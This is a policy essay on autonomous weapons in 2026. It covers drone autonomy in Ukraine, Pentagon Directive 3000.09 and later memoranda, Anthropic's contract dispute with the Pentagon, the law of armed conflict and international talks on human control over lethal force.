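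Some reports from 2026 describe drones that can attack without a person choosing each target. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described a drone called Bumblebee that can pick out a target from a stored database and attack it with or without a pilot, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua. Small Wars Journal describes a claim by the developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten Ukrainian drones cut their links near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Ukraine has not confirmed this, and the claim comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who works in the drone business.

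The evidence is stronger for a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* recounts a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian commanders and specialists concluded that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building instead.

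The specialists relied partly on drones from other attacks. Two that had failed to explode contained small Nvidia computers, and the drones had no antennas for remote control. The missing antennas alone would not prove autonomy, because a drone can follow a programmed route without them. Stronger evidence came from an unencrypted module, which held terrain images and code that the specialists interpreted as training to attack certain objects, including propane tanks. International Business Times calls the theory confirmed, but Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, more carefully qualified it with "if".

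If the account is right, the drone's operators had restricted it to one area and probably to a few kinds of target, and it could explode only once. These limits did not protect the people at the petrol station, because the operators had sent the drone there and, in effect, set it to search for fuel. Without an antenna, it also could not receive an order to abort.

### When do limits preserve tempo and precision?

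A limit adds almost no delay if people set it before the engagement begins. The ship's commander in the earlier example spends perhaps half an hour on the rule, and the machine then responds as quickly as it would with no rule. A narrow target class can also make recognition more accurate, since the software has fewer things to tell apart.

Individual approval takes time, but often not enough to matter. If a rocket launcher needs fifteen minutes to pack up and leave, ten seconds of approval is about 1 per cent of the time available. When two drones close on each other at 100 metres a second, the gap between them shrinks by a kilometre in those ten seconds. A force can therefore keep individual approval for slow targets and use rules set in advance for fast ones.

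Jamming makes requiring human approval a greater disadvantage, though how much greater depends on when the link fails. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and jamming cuts the link to 30 before the pilot has chosen a target and to 50 afterwards. The other 20 stay connected to the end.

| Rule when the link fails | Drones that can complete an attack | Attacks on a target no person has seen |
|---|---|---|
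| Turn back | 20 | 0 |
| Continue only to a target the pilot has marked | 70 | 0 |
| Search for another target if necessary | 100 | 30 |

With these numbers, terminal guidance recovers 50 of the 80 lost attacks without letting the machine choose a target. If the enemy could jam the whole route, most links would fail earlier and terminal guidance would recover far fewer attacks. Reports that Ukrainian pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact suggest that terminal guidance suits many of their attacks.

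Drones can also keep their link to the pilot through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine do this. He adds that some units have reduced the resolution of their video to avoid detection, so a pilot who remains in control may still see only a blurred image of what they are approving.

Some limits on autonomy have little effect. When Hawley wrote, Patriot and similar systems had been required to have "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. He says that people claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his experience, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

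Ukraine may have a similar gap. Small Wars Journal writes that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of target interception, which seems to conflict with the widespread use of terminal guidance on its drones. The prohibition may cover only the choice of target, in which case the drones may comply, but if it covers the whole final stage, Ukrainian units break it every day.

### The case for wider autonomy

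Supporters of wider autonomy can point first to missions where a drone cannot stay in contact with its operator. A drone searching for supply lorries far behind the front may lose contact long before it finds one. If a person had to approve each strike, the army would have to give up such missions, and its own soldiers might die because the supplies reached enemy troops.

Ukraine has a smaller army than Russia and hopes that one person will eventually control many drones, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. Requiring a person to approve each target limits that number. If each drone finds a possible target every five minutes and each approval takes 15 seconds, one operator is fully occupied with 20 drones. That is still far more than one drone per pilot, so an army could expand its fleet considerably before approval became the main obstacle. Steckler reports that coordinated groups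 of drones remain immature and still have at least one pilot.

If an opponent's drones attack without waiting for human approval, a force that requires it could also lose drones, launchers and people while it waits. Small Wars Journal predicts that this pressure will spread, and that commanders will come to see removing people from the decision as a practical necessity before anyone has formally allowed it.

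This is a good argument for faster defences, but it doesn't justify removing every limit. A force can let its interceptors attack small drones automatically while requiring a person to choose targets on the ground. The opponent's speed matters more against drones, and a mistake there is less likely to kill someone. Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks for a similar reason, and he warns that crews who trust the machine too little can also fail.

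Misidentification is the strongest objection to a general expansion of autonomy, though people also misidentify targets. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorising his Ranger platoon to fire in Afghanistan in 2009 after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to agree. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting it decide whether to fire in close combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot.

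His story shows an experienced leader with good equipment making a mistake, so it could equally support the other side. But another platoon leader might have hesitated, while a thousand drones with the same model will tend to make the same mistake whenever they encounter the same misleading sight. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. Even their use there needs care, because the Patriots made their mistakes in the air, among thousands of friendly flights.

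Escalation is a more speculative danger. Small Wars Journal describes a scenario in which automated forces react to each other too quickly for leaders to calm a crisis, and compares it to a "flash crash", a sudden collapse in a market where computers trade. No known battle has gone this way, but the F/A-18 shooting shows one step of the process. Interference produced a false track, and an automatic system responded with a real missile. If this had happened between two hostile countries, the other side might have fired back. A cap on the number of automatic engagements would at least force a pause, giving someone time to ask what had happened.

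Investigators also have more difficulty establishing who is responsible for a strike when a drone has no link and destroys itself on impact. Small Wars Journal notes that they may have no operator's log or video to examine. The specialists in Zaporizhzhia could read the Russian software partly because it was unencrypted, but a careful manufacturer can easily encrypt it. An army that wants to answer for its strikes can record on the ground, before each launch, who set the target types, area and duration, and which software version the drone carried.

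## Who sets the limits, and what do the rules now require?

Before an operator sets a drone's target types, area and flight time, someone more senior has decided that the force may own that kind of drone. In the United States, the Pentagon makes that decision under its own policy, which it can change. The law of armed conflict applies to attacks with any weapon, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

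### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

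Suppose an officer sees four tanks on a road and sends a drone to attack them. The drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, even if it steers itself for the last few kilometres. If he instead tells the same drone to attack any tank of that model within a ten-kilometre square, it counts as autonomous. The terminal guidance Ukraine uses, in which the pilot marks the target, would count as semi-autonomous.

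Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each attack. The directive defines autonomous weapons to include some that nobody supervises after launch, and provides a way to approve them. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement varies between weapons and situations. A commander can therefore exercise judgement before launch, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target.

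The directive does not define the phrase, as the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, pointed out in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for passing up the chance to clarify it. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the wording was unchanged from the earlier version and was central to the American position at the UN.

Some flexibility is sensible, because a rule that a person must approve every shot would leave a ship almost defenceless against ten missiles at once. But an undefined standard is hard to fail, since a reviewer who thinks a design leaves too little to human judgment has no text to cite. The Pentagon could keep most of the flexibility and be more specific, for example by requiring a person to approve each attack on ground targets near civilians.

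### Reviews, exemptions and gaps

A new autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they must verify that:

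- the design keeps engagements within the time and area that the commander intends, and otherwise ends the engagement or asks an operator;
- testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts;
- operators can understand the controls and switch functions off;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon;
- someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, its data or its use.

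The first item makes operating limits a condition of approval. Testers can check this condition, so it is probably more useful than the phrase about judgement.

The directive requires officials to reduce the chance of an unintended engagement to an "acceptable" level while still meeting the mission's objectives. Officials decide what level is acceptable, which need not be zero, and the directive doesn't require them to publish it.

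A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. This addresses software updates that expand what a weapon can do, but it does not define how large a change must be to require new reviews. If developers add one vehicle type a month, perhaps no single update is substantial, but after a year the weapon can attack twelve more kinds of target.

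Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attack, provided the supervised weapons engage equipment and not people. The exemption for supervised weapons fits systems such as Aegis and Patriot. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, yet the policy now treats this type of system as routine. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews for any weapon in cases of urgent military need.

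The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or software that is not part of a weapon system. It binds only the Defense Department, so the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, does not have to follow it, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic observed.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the AI-enabled kill chain is itself a weapon system, because its software combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. On this view, the Pentagon should regulate the software as well as the drone or missile at the end of the chain. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) makes a more modest case. It agrees that there is no shared understanding of what an autonomous weapon is, but argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than replace them.

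The directive may already cover fully automatic targeting. If software picks a target and sends a fire order to a launcher, which fires without anyone's approval, the software and launcher together can select and engage targets without further intervention. The gap in coverage is widest when an officer clicks "approve" after a few seconds. Under the directive, the decision is then the officer's, and the software that found, ranked and described the target needs no senior review.

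The strike in Minab is a good reason to close this gap, since a weapon review of the Tomahawk could not have found the outdated record. But a broad definition could require senior officials to review every database and map that a headquarters uses, and every update to them. The officials would have to approve most changes without looking closely. A narrower rule could apply only to software that nominates targets or matches them with weapons, and could require tests of how often the software flags outdated records.

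The 2023 version of the directive requires rigorous testing of any weapon that contains AI, and the weapon's use of AI must be consistent with the Pentagon's five ethical principles. The directive does not cover the use and testing of AI in decision-support software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates this gap by reporting that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI.

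### The ethical principles in practice

The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020. Its AI should be:

- *responsible*, meaning that people use judgement and remain accountable;
- *equitable*, with deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias;
- *traceable*, so that staff can understand and audit it;
- *reliable*, with defined uses and testing for those uses;
- *governable*, so that people can switch off a system that misbehaves.

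A 2021 memo turned these into six tenets for running AI programmes. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the office's survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements didn't align with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about responsible AI had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

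The ten projects surveyed are about 3 per cent of the more than 300 the Pentagon has under way, and some were at an early stage, so the survey can't establish how common the problem is. It does show a weakness in the rules. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, explained that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. The directive makes the principles mandatory for AI in weapons, but programme managers for decision-support software can treat them as advice.

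### The June memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The stated aims are to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial products, assure their reliability and keep commanders accountable.

The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy this definition. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the text, though Trump accuses competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

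Trump also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid. Trump ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within the same 90 days.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

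The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of an updated directive, so nobody outside the government could tell whether the Pentagon had missed the deadline or had issued a text without publishing it. In the spring it had issued its targeting doctrine without publishing it, so it may have done the same with the directive.

### What the April doctrine foresees

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces fire at. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained it and published an account in June, which NDTV carried.

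In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that fast wars and enemy advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Approval and monitoring have very different results when people are too busy to check every strike. Suppose software proposes 80 strikes in an hour and an officer has time to examine 50. The other 30 don't happen if each strike needs approval, but they go ahead unexamined if the AI starts each strike unless someone stops it.

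The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the document does not supply. Forces must "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications", and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The revision also expands the material on reducing civilian harm, although the Pentagon had by then cut most of the specialists who did this work.

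When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. But the promise to keep a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions, and the Pentagon can decide which decisions are critical. Taken literally, the reply also fits badly with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, unless the official did not regard those older systems as AI.

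### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would join 11 existing combatant commands, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is meant to spread drones and robots through the US military faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump a choice of commander by 7 January.

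Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs statutory authorisation. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It adds that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. Project Agincourt's leaders have written that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

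The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying weapons more expensive than the ones lost. The published wording contains nothing about limits or human judgement. That may only be because Directive 3000.09, which the command would still have to follow, already covers them.

The project's way of choosing weapons could strain the directive's reviews. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which the project's leaders promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems survive. Combat will reveal faults that test ranges miss, but the directive counts any operational use as fielding, even of a prototype. A new autonomous weapon therefore needs both senior reviews before its first combat trial, unless it is exempt or has a waiver.

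Hegseth has already set a deadline for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a September memo, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless there has been a material change, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This is reasonable for equipment that soldiers need urgently against an identifiable threat. But ten days would be short for a weapon that learns from data and searches for targets on the ground, because lawyers can judge such a weapon only if testers have already established what it mistakes for a target.

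### Anthropic's contract limits

A supplier can try to set limits too. Anthropic, which supplies Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks, wanted to keep contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

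In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use that Anthropic wanted to rule out, but said a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

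Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's actions in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a leading American technology firm. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could endanger military systems, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's action, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation while it considered a separate challenge. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that by late October Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear that challenge, a request companies usually make after losing before a smaller panel of judges.

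Meanwhile, the June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, block its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

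The two sides disagreed more than their statements suggest. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "any lawful use" includes weapons that Anthropic's restriction excluded. If the Pentagon has no plans for such weapons, the restriction would have constrained it little in 2026, but might have constrained it more later, given the future described in the April doctrine.

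Such a limit can be hard for a supplier to enforce. A contract binds the customer, but the supplier usually can't see what happens on a classified network. It can train a model to refuse some requests, but a request containing one image and a question may not show whether a weapon or an analyst will use the answer. The customer can also switch suppliers, as happened when Google left Project Maven and Palantir took on much of the work.

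Whether a supplier should set limits depends on the type of limit. Amodei's claim about reliability resembles an engine maker's warning about the temperature at which its engine fails. Developers have often tested their models more than the customer has, and an armed force that ignores such a warning puts its own soldiers at risk. A remote switch that lets a company stop a system during a battle is much harder to defend, because soldiers could die over a commercial or political disagreement. The contractual ban on certain uses falls between these. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's directors, and a headquarters would struggle to follow a different set of rules from each supplier. But a company is entitled to decide what it will sell, and the government had left the standard for human judgement undefined. It would be better for Congress to set a general rule. Until it does, a supplier can openly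 decline work that it thinks its product cannot do safely.

### What the law of armed conflict demands

Three duties in the law of armed conflict limit how armed forces may use AI. Suppose a commander wants to attack a rocket launcher parked 60 metres from a clinic.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, which here include the launcher but not the clinic. A weapon that cannot reliably distinguish a launcher from an ambulance is unlawful to use where both may be present, though it might be lawful in empty desert.

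*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate that a particular bomb would probably injure ten patients. But the law doesn't specify how many injured patients would be excessive for destroying a launcher, so the commander has to decide.

*Precaution* requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The commander might use a smaller bomb or wait until the launcher drives off. Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that searches for an hour without a radio link, even if patients move into a tent beside the launcher after take-off. The commander therefore has to allow for such changes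 beforehand, by shortening the flight or choosing an emptier area.

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out all three duties. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of its content as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Article 36 of the Protocol also requires states to review each new weapon, during its development or before acquiring it, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Russia are parties. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy.

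These reviews have limits. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Lawyers assess the weapon's normal use, not each strike. A state may also decide that targeting software is not a weapon, or that a retrained model is not a new weapon.

### Talks at the UN and beyond

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts on the subject first met in 2017. In 2019 its members agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

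The group has since worked on the elements of a possible agreement. Many in the discussion favour a two-tier approach that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a text that more than a hundred others support. The group's mandate ran to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. States would have to ratify any treaty text adopted there before it bound them.

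In the UN General Assembly no country has a veto. Each autumn its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The General Assembly's resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons have very broad support, but the countries that matter most for these weapons are becoming less supportive. The United States voted for the first resolution and, along with Russia, against the third. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban and described the weapons as "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". The General Assembly cannot impose a ban, because its resolutions on disarmament do not bind states.

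The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have a wider scope, which includes decision support. Their texts have become more specific, while fewer governments have been willing to sign. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number supported a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

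### Four positions on human control

| | What it asks for | View of a new treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Opposes one |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement"; no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons | Has argued that existing law is enough |
| China | Human control, with a ban on weapons it classes as unacceptable | Supports one for a narrow class |
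| International Committee of the Red Cross | A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people; strict limits on the others | Supports one |

China's position may prohibit very little, although it sounds stricter than the American one. China considers a weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, operates without any human control at any stage, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions to be unacceptable, adding an abort button would make it acceptable.

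After two senior reviews, the United States could field a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for artillery for one hour with no radio link. Britain could also field it if it regarded a commander's choice of area and time as enough involvement. China's ban wouldn't cover the drone, because it attacks only artillery and doesn't learn during the flight. The Red Cross would not ban it outright but would confine it to places without civilians, and would object that nobody can intervene after launch. If the developer trained the drone to attack soldiers on foot, the Red Cross would prohibit it, while the American rules would require new reviews but could still allow it.

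### Which rules bind, and who enforces them?

| Text | Does it bind? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, all parties to a conflict | National and military courts; international courts where they have jurisdiction |
| Article 36 reviews | Yes, states in the 1977 Protocol | Each state reviews itself |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | The Pentagon, which can also waive or rewrite it |
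| June 2026 memorandum | Yes, federal agencies | The president; it creates no rights that others can enforce in court |
| April 2026 doctrine | Guides commanders | The chain of command |
| UN resolutions and REAIM declarations | No | Nobody, apart from political pressure |

Of these, only the law of armed conflict can send a commander to prison, but it is enforced slowly and usually after people have died. The United States, Russia, China and Israel do not belong to the International Criminal Court, which also limits the court's reach. The directive can stop a weapon before anyone uses it, but the officials who enforce it work for the department that wants the weapon.

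Congress could strengthen the American rules by making them law, since a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. In 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The U.S. Senate bill *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would write a policy on autonomous weapons into the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. The policy, whose sponsors aren't trying to stop these weapons, begins with a commitment to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable" and then sets out safeguards.
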